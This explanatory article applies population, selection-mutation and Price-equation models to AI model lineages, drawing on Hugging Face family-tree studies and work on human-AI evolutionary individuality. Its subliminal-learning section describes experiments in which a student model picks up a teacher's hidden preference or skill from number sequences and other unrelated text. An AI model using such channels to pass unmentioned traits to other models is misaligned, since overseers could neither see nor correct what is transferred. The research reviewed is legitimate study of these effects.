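# Modelling AI Systems with Ecological and Evolutionary Mathematics

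## What do population, evolutionary and ecological models describe?

Population biology is the study of how groups of living things change in size and make-up. Most of its equations date from between the 1830s and the 1970s, and biologists use them on fisheries, epidemics, crop pests and the spread of genes. The equations can describe any units that multiply, differ from one another and disappear, since none contains a term for cells or DNA. A unit is one member of a population, and the modeller chooses what to count as one. Researchers have therefore begun to apply the equations to families of released AI models, programs that write their successors, and crowds of interacting software agents.

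The equations track either abundance, the number of units, or frequency, the share of the population that each variant holds. The two can give very different pictures of the same events, because a variant's share can rise even while the whole population is dying out. Suppose a population has 100 units of variant A and 900 of variant B, and each A leaves on average 1.2 units in the next generation while each B leaves 1.0. After 20 generations there are about 3,834 A's and still 900 B's, so A's share has risen from 10 to 81 percent although B's numbers have not fallen. If both rates are halved, to 0.6 and 0.5, A's share still rises to 81 percent on paper, but the expected size of the whole population after 20 generations is less than one hundredth of a unit, so it would almost certainly have died out long before then.

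### Counting units

The simplest model of abundance is exponential growth:

dN/dt = rN

Here N is the number of units, t is time, dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, and r is the birth rate per unit minus the death rate per unit. The solution is N(t) = N(0)eʳᵗ. A variant whose numbers grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation has r = ln 1.2, about 0.18, and doubles roughly every four generations.

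Nothing grows like that for long. Logistic growth adds a ceiling K, the carrying capacity, which is the number of units that the surroundings can support:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

With r = 0.2 and K = 1,000, a population of 100 gains 18 units per time step, a population of 500 gains 50, a population of 900 gains 18 again, and a population of 1,000 stops growing. The graph of population against time is S-shaped.

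Populations also affect each other. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2022), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, start from the general form dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢgᵢ(N₁, …, Nₙ), in which Nᵢ is the number of units of type i and gᵢ is that type's growth rate per unit, which may depend on the numbers of every type present. The Lotka-Volterra equations are the case where the dependence is a straight line:

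dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ)

Σⱼ means "add up over all types j". rᵢ is the growth rate of type i when it is rare and alone, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of one unit of type j on the growth rate of type i. If aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ are both negative, the two types compete. If both are positive, the types help each other. If aᵢⱼ is positive and aⱼᵢ is negative, type i lives off type j, as foxes live off rabbits. aᵢᵢ is a type's effect on itself, and setting it to −rᵢ/K recovers logistic growth.

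The competition coefficients determine whether two types can coexist. Suppose each type could reach 1,000 units alone. If a rival unit slows a type's growth half as much as another unit of that type does, the two types settle at about 667 units each. If a rival unit slows it one and a half times as much, a balance at 400 units each is possible but unstable, and whichever type starts with more units drives the other out.

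### Following shares

Write xᵢ for the share of type i, that is, Nᵢ divided by the total number of units. A share rises when its type grows faster than the population as a whole, and the quotient rule of calculus turns that remark into the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σⱼ xⱼgⱼ

ḡ is the average growth rate across the population. Anything that slows all types by the same amount cancels out of the difference gᵢ − ḡ, so a food shortage that slows every type equally does not affect how the shares change over time. If crowding slows some types more than others, the shares may also depend on the total population size, and the modeller then has to track the number of each type as well as its share.

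When each gᵢ is a constant, the type with the highest growth rate eventually takes over the whole population, however rare it was at the start. Bratus and colleagues contrast this with a case where a type's growth rate is proportional to its own share, gᵢ = kᵢxᵢ, with kᵢ a fixed coefficient. The survivor is then the type with the largest product of coefficient and starting share. If A has a coefficient of 1.2 and a starting share of 10 percent, and B has a coefficient of 1.0 and the other 90 percent, the products are 0.12 and 0.90, so B survives. A would need a starting share above about 45.5 percent to win. In a third arrangement, the hypercycle, each type in a closed ring needs the one before it to grow, and all the types persist. A higher coefficient therefore guarantees that a type will win only under particular assumptions about how the types affect each other's growth.

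### Fitness, heredity and chance

Fitness is the expected number of descendants a unit leaves, not its strength, quality or usefulness. A variant that everyone dislikes is still fit if everyone copies it. Counting offspring doesn't always measure fitness, because the timing of reproduction also matters. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes two types that both split into two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The first type multiplies by 2 per day and the second by about 1.41, so after ten days a single ancestor of the first type has 1,024 descendants and one of the second has 32. The examples here therefore give all types the same generation time.

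Heredity is the resemblance of offspring to their parents. One way to measure it is to plot the offspring's trait against the parent's and take the slope of the best-fit line. A slope of 1 means that a difference between two parents reappears in full between their offspring, and a slope of 0 means that it disappears.

Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) combines these notions in a recipe that biologists and philosophers have quoted for half a century. According to this recipe, a population evolves by natural selection while three conditions hold: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring correlate with their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. The last condition is stricter than necessary. If tall parents have more offspring this year and height is heritable, the average height goes up, even if height makes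 no difference to anyone's success next year. Godfrey-Smith notes that Lewontin later required only that the varying trait be heritable.

The recipe is deliberately general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and counted cultural transmission as well as genes. He also did not require scarcity, so two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random and may even be directed at an improvement, and he does not distinguish natural selection from a breeder's choices. He treats pure culling, where some types die faster and nobody reproduces, as only a fragment of the process.

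Finite populations also drift, meaning that their make-up changes through chance alone. The equations above leave drift out because they follow averages. A standard model that includes it is the process Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, in which the population has a fixed size. At each step, one unit, drawn with a probability that rises with its fitness, makes a copy, and one unit drawn at random dies. Eventually one variant holds every place. If A and B are equally fit and A starts with 10 percent of the places, A takes over 10 percent of the time. If A has its advantage of 1.2 to 1.0 and starts with 10 places out of 100, it takes over about 84 percent of the time. If it starts with the same share in a population of 10, it takes over only about 20 percent of the time. The replicator equation predicts that A takes over in both cases where it has the advantage.

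### When copying goes wrong

The selection-mutation model adds imperfect copying. It goes back to Manfred Eigen's work of 1971 on mutation in long genomes, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets it out in a form that fits the running example. Each type j has a fitness fⱼ. A table Q holds the copying errors: the entry Qᵢⱼ is the probability that an offspring of a type j parent comes out as type i, so each column of the table adds up to 1. The numbers in the next generation are then

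Nᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ QᵢⱼfⱼNⱼ(t)

Each parent of type j leaves fⱼ offspring, and a fraction Qᵢⱼ of them are of type i. Dividing the number of offspring of each type by the total number of offspring gives each type's share.

Suppose that 5 percent of A's offspring turn into B and that B always copies itself faithfully. If x is A's share, the average fitness of the population is 1.2x + 1.0(1 − x), or 1 + 0.2x. A parent of type A leaves 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14 offspring that are still A. So A's share in the next generation is

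x′ = 1.14x / (1 + 0.2x)

A's share stops changing when 1 + 0.2x equals 1.14, which happens at x = 0.7. A settles at 70 percent, and B persists because some of A's offspring are always B's. If 20 percent of A's offspring turn into B, an A parent leaves only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 offspring of its own kind, while a B parent leaves 1.0, so A disappears.

| Generation | A's share, perfect copying | A's share, 5% of offspring turn into B | A's share, 20% turn into B |
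|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 40.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 81.0% | 48.7% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 99.4% | 67.8% | 1.4% |
| Long run | 100% | 70% | 0% |

Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, analyse almost the same two-type system and call the product of fitness and faithful fraction the replacement rate. The fitter type persists only while its replacement rate exceeds its rival's. In the running example, A settles at 40 percent of the population when a tenth of its offspring turn into B, and at 10 percent when 15 percent do. It disappears when the error rate exceeds one in six, the break-even point, which biologists call the error threshold. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* stresses that this loss occurs even in an infinite population, where chance plays no part. Bull and colleagues point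 out that in a finite population where B's never turn back into A's, random drift will eventually remove A even below the threshold. If a few B's do turn back into A's, A never vanishes completely, though it can become very rare.

To extend the same logic to more than two types, Harris collects the products Qᵢⱼfⱼ in a matrix. If the number of types is finite and one eigenvalue is larger than all the others, the population converges on the matrix's leading eigenvector, a mix of types whose proportions stay the same each generation. The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which the whole population then grows each generation. For the 5 percent case it is 1.14, not 1.2. A type on a high but narrow fitness peak, surrounded by mutants with low fitness, can therefore lose to a type on a lower, broader plateau whose mutants do nearly as well. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and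 Harris cites experiments on viruses that support it.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The models so far start from rules and work out what happens. The equation George Price found around 1970 instead takes any change in an average trait and splits it into two parts. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives a short derivation in much the following form.

Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in parents of type i, xᵢ their share and fᵢ their fitness, with f̄ the average fitness. Let xᵢ′ be the share of the offspring whose parents were of type i. By the meaning of fitness, xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ/f̄. Let zᵢ′ be the average trait among those offspring. The change in the population's average trait, Δz̄, is the new average minus the old:

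Δz̄ = Σᵢ xᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σᵢ xᵢ′zᵢ changes nothing and lets one regroup:

Δz̄ = Σᵢ (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)zᵢ + Σᵢ xᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

In the first sum, xᵢ′ − xᵢ equals xᵢ(fᵢ/f̄ − 1), which makes the sum equal to the covariance of fitness and trait divided by average fitness. (The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when high values of the one tend to go with high values of the other.) The second sum is an average of the changes between parent and offspring, in which parents with more offspring count for more. Writing Δz for that change and E for the average over parents gives the usual form:

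Δz̄ = Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(fΔz)/f̄

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the equation's first term selection and its second transmission. Selection is the change caused by some parents leaving more offspring than others. Transmission covers all other change, including mutation.

We can calculate the two terms for the first generation of the 5 percent case. If z is 1 for an A and 0 for a B, the average of z is A's share, 0.1. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02.

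- **Selection:** the average of fitness times trait is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, and the product of the averages is 1.02 × 0.1 = 0.102. The covariance is 0.018. Divided by 1.02, it comes to +0.0176.
- **Transmission:** a share of 0.12/1.02 = 0.1176 of the offspring have A parents, and the average trait in that group has slipped from 1 to 0.95. The term is 0.1176 × (−0.05) = −0.0059.

The sum is +0.0118, and A's share goes from 10 to 11.2 percent, as in the table. The definition of xᵢ′ matters here because 11.8 percent of the offspring descend from A's, but only 11.2 percent are A's. At the resting point of 70 percent, the selection term is +0.0368 and the transmission term is −0.0368. Selection is still acting there, with a term twice as large as in the first generation, but copying errors cancel its effect.

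Because the equation follows from definitions alone, it holds for any population, but it predicts nothing without the fitnesses and copying errors, and biologists still argue over how much it explains. It is useful for finding hidden assumptions, though. Godfrey-Smith gives a toy population that meets all of Lewontin's conditions but does not change. Three short individuals of height 1 and two tall ones of height 2 leave one offspring each, the same height as themselves. A third tall individual leaves seven, four of height 2 and three of height 1. On average, tall individuals have more offspring and taller offspring, yet the population's average height stays at 1.5 because the selection term (+0.25) and the transmission term (−0.25) cancel. In the 20 percent case of the running example, A even goes extinct, although A and B differ, A is fitter, and the slope of offspring on parent is 0.8,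 which breeders would call strong heredity.

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection follows when the trait in question is fitness itself. Put z = f. If every offspring is a perfect copy and the fitness of each type stays fixed, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls, and it rises faster the more the types differ in fitness. In the running example, the initial variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.0036, so the predicted rise is 0.0036/1.02 = 0.0035, which matches the actual increase from 1.02 to 1.0235. Once only A remains, the variance is zero and average fitness stops rising.

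The statistician Ronald Fisher published the theorem in 1930, but his vague wording misled readers for decades. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) recounts Price's explanation that readers took Fisher to mean the total change in fitness, when he meant only the part due to selection. The theorem therefore covers only one of the two terms, and average fitness can fall when copying is imperfect. In the 5 percent case, a population that starts with only A's drops from an average fitness of 1.2 to 1.19 in one generation, and eventually to 1.14.

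According to LaGatta, Page and Nowak showed that in continuous time the Price equation is equivalent to both the Lotka-Volterra equations and the replicator equation with mutation added.

### When success depends on what others do

In the running example, A's fitness is 1.2 whoever its neighbours are. Evolutionary game theory instead studies how strategies spread when the success of each depends on what the others in the population do. The replicator equation then has gᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼxⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i from meeting type j.

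John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the central idea of evolutionary game theory in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread. If E(S, T) is the payoff to strategy S against strategy T, then S is evolutionarily stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). The second condition covers an alternative that does as well against S as S does against itself. In that case, S must do better against T than T does against itself.

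The textbook case is a contest over something worth 2. Hawks fight for it and doves share or retreat. Two hawks fight at a cost of 4 to the loser, so each expects (2 − 4)/2 = −1. A hawk takes the full 2 from a dove, who gets nothing. Two doves get 1 each. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk expects 2 − 3h and a dove 1 − h. In a population of doves a lone hawk does twice as well as everyone else, so hawks spread, but only until h = 0.5, where the two expectations are equal. Playing hawk half the time is the evolutionarily stable strategy. (A half-and-half mixture of committed hawks and committed doves is a different thing, a stable state of the population, although it looks the same from outside.)

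The average payoff fell from 1 in the all-dove population to 0.5 at the stable point. Every copy was perfect and the strategy with the higher payoff spread at each moment, but the average still fell because the spread of hawks changed each strategy's payoff. An evolutionarily stable strategy need not be good for anyone, and Fisher's theorem does not cover this hawk-dove case.

### Why try this on AI

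A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the trained numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it. Developers fine-tune existing models, training them further to produce modified descendants. Firms and users keep running some versions and drop others. Because people copy, modify and retain these systems at different rates, the systems look, at least on the surface, like the populations in Lewontin's recipe. The recipe can be used even when people do the selecting, as breeders do.

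Harris argues that people decide which lineages of AI systems grow by deciding which systems receive computing power. A lineage is a unit together with all its descendants. This allocation of computing power corresponds to the fitnesses f, and the way one version gives rise to the next corresponds to the table Q. The second correspondence is weaker, because genetic mutations are small and random, while an AI system that designs its successor could change nearly everything at once.

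If the analogy holds well enough, the arithmetic applies to properties that people care about, such as reliably refusing dangerous requests. Suppose customers like this property enough to build on models that have it 20 percent more often than on rival models, but one in five fine-tuned descendants loses it and none regains it. These are the figures in the last column of the table, and the property dies out even though customers prefer it.

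## What counts as an individual, and do AI systems inherit traits?

The refusal example treated released models as the units and their fine-tunes as the offspring. Other choices also fit the equations, but they can change the results. Suppose a developer releases a base model, meaning one trained from scratch on general data, and three fine-tunes of it, and servers are running 10,000 copies in total. We could count these as one lineage, four files of weights or 10,000 instances.

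Suppose 7,000 of the instances run the base model and 1,000 run each fine-tune, and only the base model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Refusal then has a share of 25 percent among files and 70 percent among instances. If the firms that run the copies switch 6,000 instances from the base model to one of the fine-tunes, the share falls to 10 percent among instances but stays at 25 percent among files, because nobody has made or deleted a file. A modeller would therefore see fast selection against refusal when counting instances, but no change when counting files. If the modeller counted lineages, there would be only one unit and therefore no shares to track.

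Measures of fitness also conflict in real data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) surveyed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children, but a classifier that detects explicit pictures had the most downloads. Which of the two is fitter depends on whether a child or a download counts as a descendant.

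### Six candidates

Birth, death and inheritance mean something different for each possible unit. The generation times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Unit | Birth | Death | What offspring inherit | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File of weights | A developer trains an existing file further and saves the result | The last copy disappears, or people stop using it | The parent's weights, altered by training | Days to months |
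| Instance | A server loads a file and runs it | The server stops the process | Nothing from other instances, since the weights come from the file | Seconds to weeks |
| Agent with tools and memory | Someone, or another agent, starts a copy with the same instructions and notes | An operator shuts it down or wipes its memory | Instructions and notes, including what the agent has learned | Hours to months |
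| Model family | A developer trains a new base model from scratch | Nobody runs or builds on any member | No weights, though often data, code and methods | Months to years |
| Persona carried by prompts | Someone puts the text into a new conversation | Nobody uses the text any more | The wording, with edits | Minutes to days |
| Human-AI pair | A child receives an AI system with contents from a parent's | One partner dies or stops working | Genes, plus data that the parent's system gathered | Decades |

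The file of weights is the easiest unit to treat like an organism. A LessWrong post by bturtel describes digital files as replicators, Richard Dawkins's word for anything that has copies. A modeller still has to decide whether identical copies on two hard drives are one unit or two. Biologists count every bacterium in a clone separately, whereas the count of four files above doesn't include the copies people have downloaded.

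The growth equation dN/dt = rN fits instances poorly because it assumes that every unit adds to the number of births. Operators start instances when customers send requests, so running instances do not by themselves produce new ones, and doubling N need not double the births. Agents that can launch further agents fit the equation better. An instance is more like an animal's body, which dies with whatever it has learned, while the model file is more like the germ line, the cells that lead to offspring.

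A persona is a character that a model plays because of text in its prompt. The text can move between models that respond to it differently, so two personas with identical wording may behave quite differently. To measure heredity in personas, a researcher would have to specify whether the trait is the wording or the behaviour.

For files and families, we also need a rule for which models descend from which. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it starts from another model's weights and changes them, for instance by further training. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Under this rule, two base models that a firm trains from scratch a year apart are unrelated, even if the same people built both with much the same data. Laufer and colleagues also put two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 model into separate families because each is its own base model.

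### Changes that someone intended

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines descent among models in a way that a biologist would recognise. Slightly simplified, the definition is

θ_child = FT(θ_parent, D)

θ stands for a model's weights, FT for the fine-tuning procedure and D for the dataset of one task. Every model except the base model at the root has exactly one parent, and the paper assumes that the record leaves out no intermediate generation.

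A developer picks D to produce a particular change. D has no counterpart in ordinary genetics, where mutations arise without regard to what the offspring needs. Evolution by natural selection is still possible, since Godfrey-Smith allows variation to be directed, but much of the change now appears in the transmission term of the Price equation. If ten models score 50 on a test and each leaves one fine-tune that scores 55, the average rises by five points without selection, because every parent left the same number of offspring.

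Animals don't pass on the muscles they build, and they pass on what they learn only by teaching. AI systems can pass on such acquired traits, as the Hungarian research network HUN-REN stresses in its release on *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. A developer can collect conversations from thousands of instances and train on them, so that every later instance starts with the resulting traits. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who proposed it for animals before Darwin.

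Retraining can produce cumulative change without reproduction, which the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey calls "persistence without descent". Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that current language models broadly fit this description because their developers repeatedly update them and keep the improvements. If the developer replaces the old version outright, there is one unit before and one after, so the selection term is zero and the replicator equation has no competing versions to track. If the old version stays available beside the new one and users choose between them, the versions again form a small population.

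### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues have made the most extensive attempt to measure inheritance among AI models. Hugging Face stores metadata for each model, a short structured text that lists its licence, task, languages, software library and, if the uploader has declared it, its parent. The researchers treated this metadata as the model's DNA. In the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, the base model has 18 children. Five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantizations, compressed copies that store each weight less precisely. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, but the family includes 147 models over five generations.

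To measure resemblance, the researchers turned each record into a list of numbers, one for each term. The number is the count of the term in that record times the inverse of the fraction of records that contain it, so that a rare term weighs more than a common one. The similarity of two records with lists v and w is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity = v·w / (|v||w|)

The similarity score is 1 if two records have the same mix of terms and 0 if they share none. The researchers also tried a plain word count and a character-by-character comparison, and ran all three measures on model cards as well, which are the longer descriptions that developers write for users. The broad patterns were the same in all six versions.

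This part of the study covers only fine-tuning. It excludes quantizations and adapters (small sets of extra weights that attach to a model) because these rarely have offspring. That left 191,072 parent-child links. Most of the trees are shallow. By the study's counts, only 40,922 of the children, about 21 percent, have a parent that is itself a fine-tune.

Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and resemblance fell as the gap in generations or the number of links between two models grew. A biologist would expect both patterns, but two fine-tunes of the same parent were also, on average, more alike than either was to the parent, which a biologist would not expect.

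A little algebra shows why that is odd. Take a trait with several possible values. Let p₀ be the probability that a child keeps its parent's value, and p₁, p₂ and so on the probabilities that it takes each of the others. Parent and child match with probability p₀. Two siblings that change independently match with probability

p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …

Because the p's add up to 1, this sum can't exceed the largest of them. So siblings can match more often than parent and child only if some new value is more common among the children than their parent's value. If 15 percent of children change, each to a different value, parent and child match 85 percent of the time and siblings about 72 percent. If 60 percent change, all to the same value, parent and child match 40 percent of the time and siblings 52 percent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation in these families is fast and directed.

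The conclusion rests mainly on a few very large families. The researchers weighted every sibling pair equally, and a parent with n children has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750. They report about 119.8 million sibling pairs and 193 billion sibling triples, or about 1,611 triples per pair. A parent with n children has (n − 2)/3 times as many triples as pairs, so the average pair comes from a parent with roughly 4,800 children. In one arrangement of four relatives that the study examined, parent and child were more alike than siblings on two of the measures.

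### Which traits changed, and in which direction?

For single traits the researchers defined a mutation rate. If a parent has the set of values S and its child the set T, the rate for that link is

m = 1 − |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

that is, one minus the number of values they share divided by the number that either has. A parent that lists English, French and German and a child that lists French, German and Spanish share two values out of four, so m = 0.5. For a trait with one value per model, such as the licence, m is 0 if the child keeps it and 1 if not.

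Licences changed in 15 percent of 320,065 observed links. Laufer and colleagues could order the 20 most common licences so that 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Commercial or restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, are near the start of this order. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 are towards the end, as are copyleft licences, which generally require derivatives to keep the same terms. This direction is surprising because Gemma's licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass the agreement on, and the two licences that most often replace it, Apache 2.0 and MIT, have no such requirement. Some of these changes may breach the original terms. The researchers infer that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, though some may not have checked the terms.

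The task label changed in 23 percent of links. Of these changes, 95 percent followed one order, from basic tasks such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. The researchers hypothesize that this order may mirror the stages of building a machine-learning system. Languages became fewer and shifted towards English, with no comparable shift towards Chinese despite the growing number of Chinese models. Model cards shrank by about 5,000 characters from parent to child, to roughly half the parent's length. About 30 percent of derivative models had cards containing wording that marks them as automatically generated.

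Laufer and colleagues call such one-way shifts "drifts", although to a biologist drift is change by chance, and they interpret them as signs of environmental pressure. In the Price equation, these figures all belong to the transmission term, because each compares a parent with its own child. Detecting selection would require a different comparison, of whether models with permissive licences have more children than models with restrictive ones. The mutation rates do indicate how strong selection would have to be to preserve a trait. At a loss of 15 percent per generation, with no changes back, a licence persists only if its models have more than 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as many children as rivals whose licence never changes. At the 23 percent rate for tasks, the factor is 1.30.

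It is less clear how much of this concerns the models themselves. People and upload software fill in the metadata, so a fine-tuned model may be listed as English-only when it can still handle 20 languages. Software may also explain part of the similarity between siblings, since two developers who use the same fine-tuning library may get the same tags and model card template. The records don't show whether a child still refuses dangerous requests or has kept its parent's skills.

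Some parentage is also missing, because the study could use only the links that uploaders declared. If a hidden generation lies between a recorded parent and child, a trait that changes 15 percent of the time per step will appear to change about 28 percent of the time. A third of the models have no card. Hugging Face also gave every model from before March 2022 the same creation date, which could make old models look more alike than they are. The authors acknowledge the platform's changing fields as a limitation and suggest that later work examine code and weights.

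### Models with two parents

Merging means combining the weights of two or more models into one, often by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues liken it to sexual reproduction. They left merges out of their measures of resemblance because a model with two parents turns the family tree into a network. Lineage would be nearly useless as a unit if nearly all the connected models on Hugging Face belonged to a single family, which Laufer and colleagues expect could happen if merges spread. Merges are still much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

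Merging models may also reduce variation in a way that sexual reproduction does not. A child inherits whole genes from each parent, so variation survives the mixing. If a merged model's value for some trait were instead the average of its two parents' values, and parents paired at random, the trait's variance would halve in one generation. Selection would then change the trait about half as much in the next. Whether merging works this way is an open question, because averaging two models' weights does not necessarily average their behaviour.

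### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire traits from a model that is not its parent. Developers often train a student model on text that a teacher model has produced, a method called distillation, and the student picks up the skills that the text displays. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student also picked up a trait that the text did not mention, an effect they named subliminal learning.

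Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed largely the same design. They gave a teacher model a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, telling it that it loved cats. They asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student on these answers without the instruction about cats. They asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named a cat. When they used wolves instead, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student whose teacher loved owls also mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

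Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile, however. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each table of original weights W₀ and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Love of cats passed best at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64, while love of dolphins did not pass at any rank. Transfer disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers did so in 12.9 percent without the prompt it had seen during fine-tuning. They found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies there.

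Later experiments extended the result from preferences to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6 percent accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers counted letters more accurately than the base model by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student stayed at the base model's level, scoring 26.6 percent. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a new teacher and student, adapting only the attention layers of each, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. This student gained 32.5 points and reached 59.8 percent. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found transfer in models that handle both images and text, and the effect grew stronger with more of the teacher's data.

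For a population model, it matters most whether the teacher and student must be related for a trait to pass between them. Cloud and colleagues argued mathematically that they should be. If the two start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen. The largest rise was from 11.9 to 13.2 percent, and several rates fell. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different family also gained nothing in letter counting. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer requires neither the same starting weights nor the same pretraining data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base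 models, without the later training that turns them into chat assistants, which may explain some of the disagreement. So far, transfer is well supported between closely related models under particular training conditions, but disputed between unrelated ones.

Bacteria also pass genes to neighbours as well as to offspring, and biologists call this horizontal transfer. Even a little of it can change the outcome of the selection-mutation model. Recall the case where A is 20 percent fitter than B but a fifth of A's offspring turn into B, so that A dies out. Now let some of B's offspring pick up A's trait from training data that A's have written, with a probability of τx, where x is A's share and τ measures the strength of transfer. A's share in the next generation is

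x′ = [0.96x + τx(1 − x)] / (1 + 0.2x)

When A is rare, its share grows if 0.96 + τ exceeds 1, so A avoids extinction if τ is above 0.04. With τ = 0.1, A settles at 20 percent of the population, and only 2 percent of B's offspring then convert per generation. The table Q of copying errors can no longer be constant, because the chance that a B's offspring becomes an A now depends on how common A is. If transfer works only within families, the modeller needs a separate x for each family.

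### Could a person and an AI system be one unit?

Evolution has occasionally changed what counts as an individual. Complex cells descend from two kinds of microbe that once lived apart, and animals descend from single cells. Biologists call such an event a major transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a whole that reproduces as one. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that people and their AI devices could undergo such a transition fairly soon.

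For that to happen, Lewontin's three conditions (variation, unequal reproduction and heredity) would have to hold for the pairs themselves, and living near a useful machine is not enough to ensure this. Rainey argues that outside circumstances can impose all three properties on things that lack them, an idea he calls ecological scaffolding.

Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on bacteria. Sixty small wells each held a mixture of red and green cells, and a well with equal numbers of both looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 yellowest wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. Green cells grow faster than red ones, and in a control where the experimenters chose wells at random, green took over every time. When they chose by colour, the communities were still yellow after 35 rounds. The cells could not reproduce as a community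 on their own, so the experimenters did this for them by transferring the samples. Rainey expects that continued selection of this kind would favour cells that hold the community together by themselves, so that the scaffold could eventually be removed, but he bases this on theoretical models.

For people, the scaffold would be a rule, such as a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents, shaped by years of use, to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit their parents' genes and AI, and selection could act on the combination. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data. He suggests that inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, because inheritance from both tends to create conflict.

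One objection is that people have always handed down tools, yet nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer are one organism. Rainey accepts that people with tools are similar to people with AI, and that one could in principle scaffold people and hammers too. But he thinks AI differs because it learns from its user and responds in real time, which could make each partner depend on the other much faster.

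Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, carry the comparison with the complex cell further. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their argument, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), describes a possible division of labour in which people supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information. As early signs, it lists AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, which a transition would need, but they do not show that human-AI pairs reproduce as pairs. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* accepts that today's centralised systems can alter which people have more children without producing a human-AI lineage. It suggests that such a lineage could arise if AI systems reproduced on their own and then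 formed partnerships with people, or if parents reliably passed AI on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that a pair that evolved as one unit would still need further organisation before it counted as one mind.

Human-AI pairs would have difficulty passing AI traits from parent to child. If everyone uses the same few models, pairs can differ on the AI side only in their stored data and settings, which would have to survive dozens of model replacements before the next human generation inherits them. Selection on pairs would also be slow. Suppose 10 percent of pairs have a trait that gives them 5 percent more children, and that every child inherits it. By the replicator equation, the trait takes about 90 generations to reach 90 percent of pairs, or some 2,250 years at 25 years per generation. A trait could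 spread much faster if people copied each other's settings, but then the pairs would not be reproducing as units.

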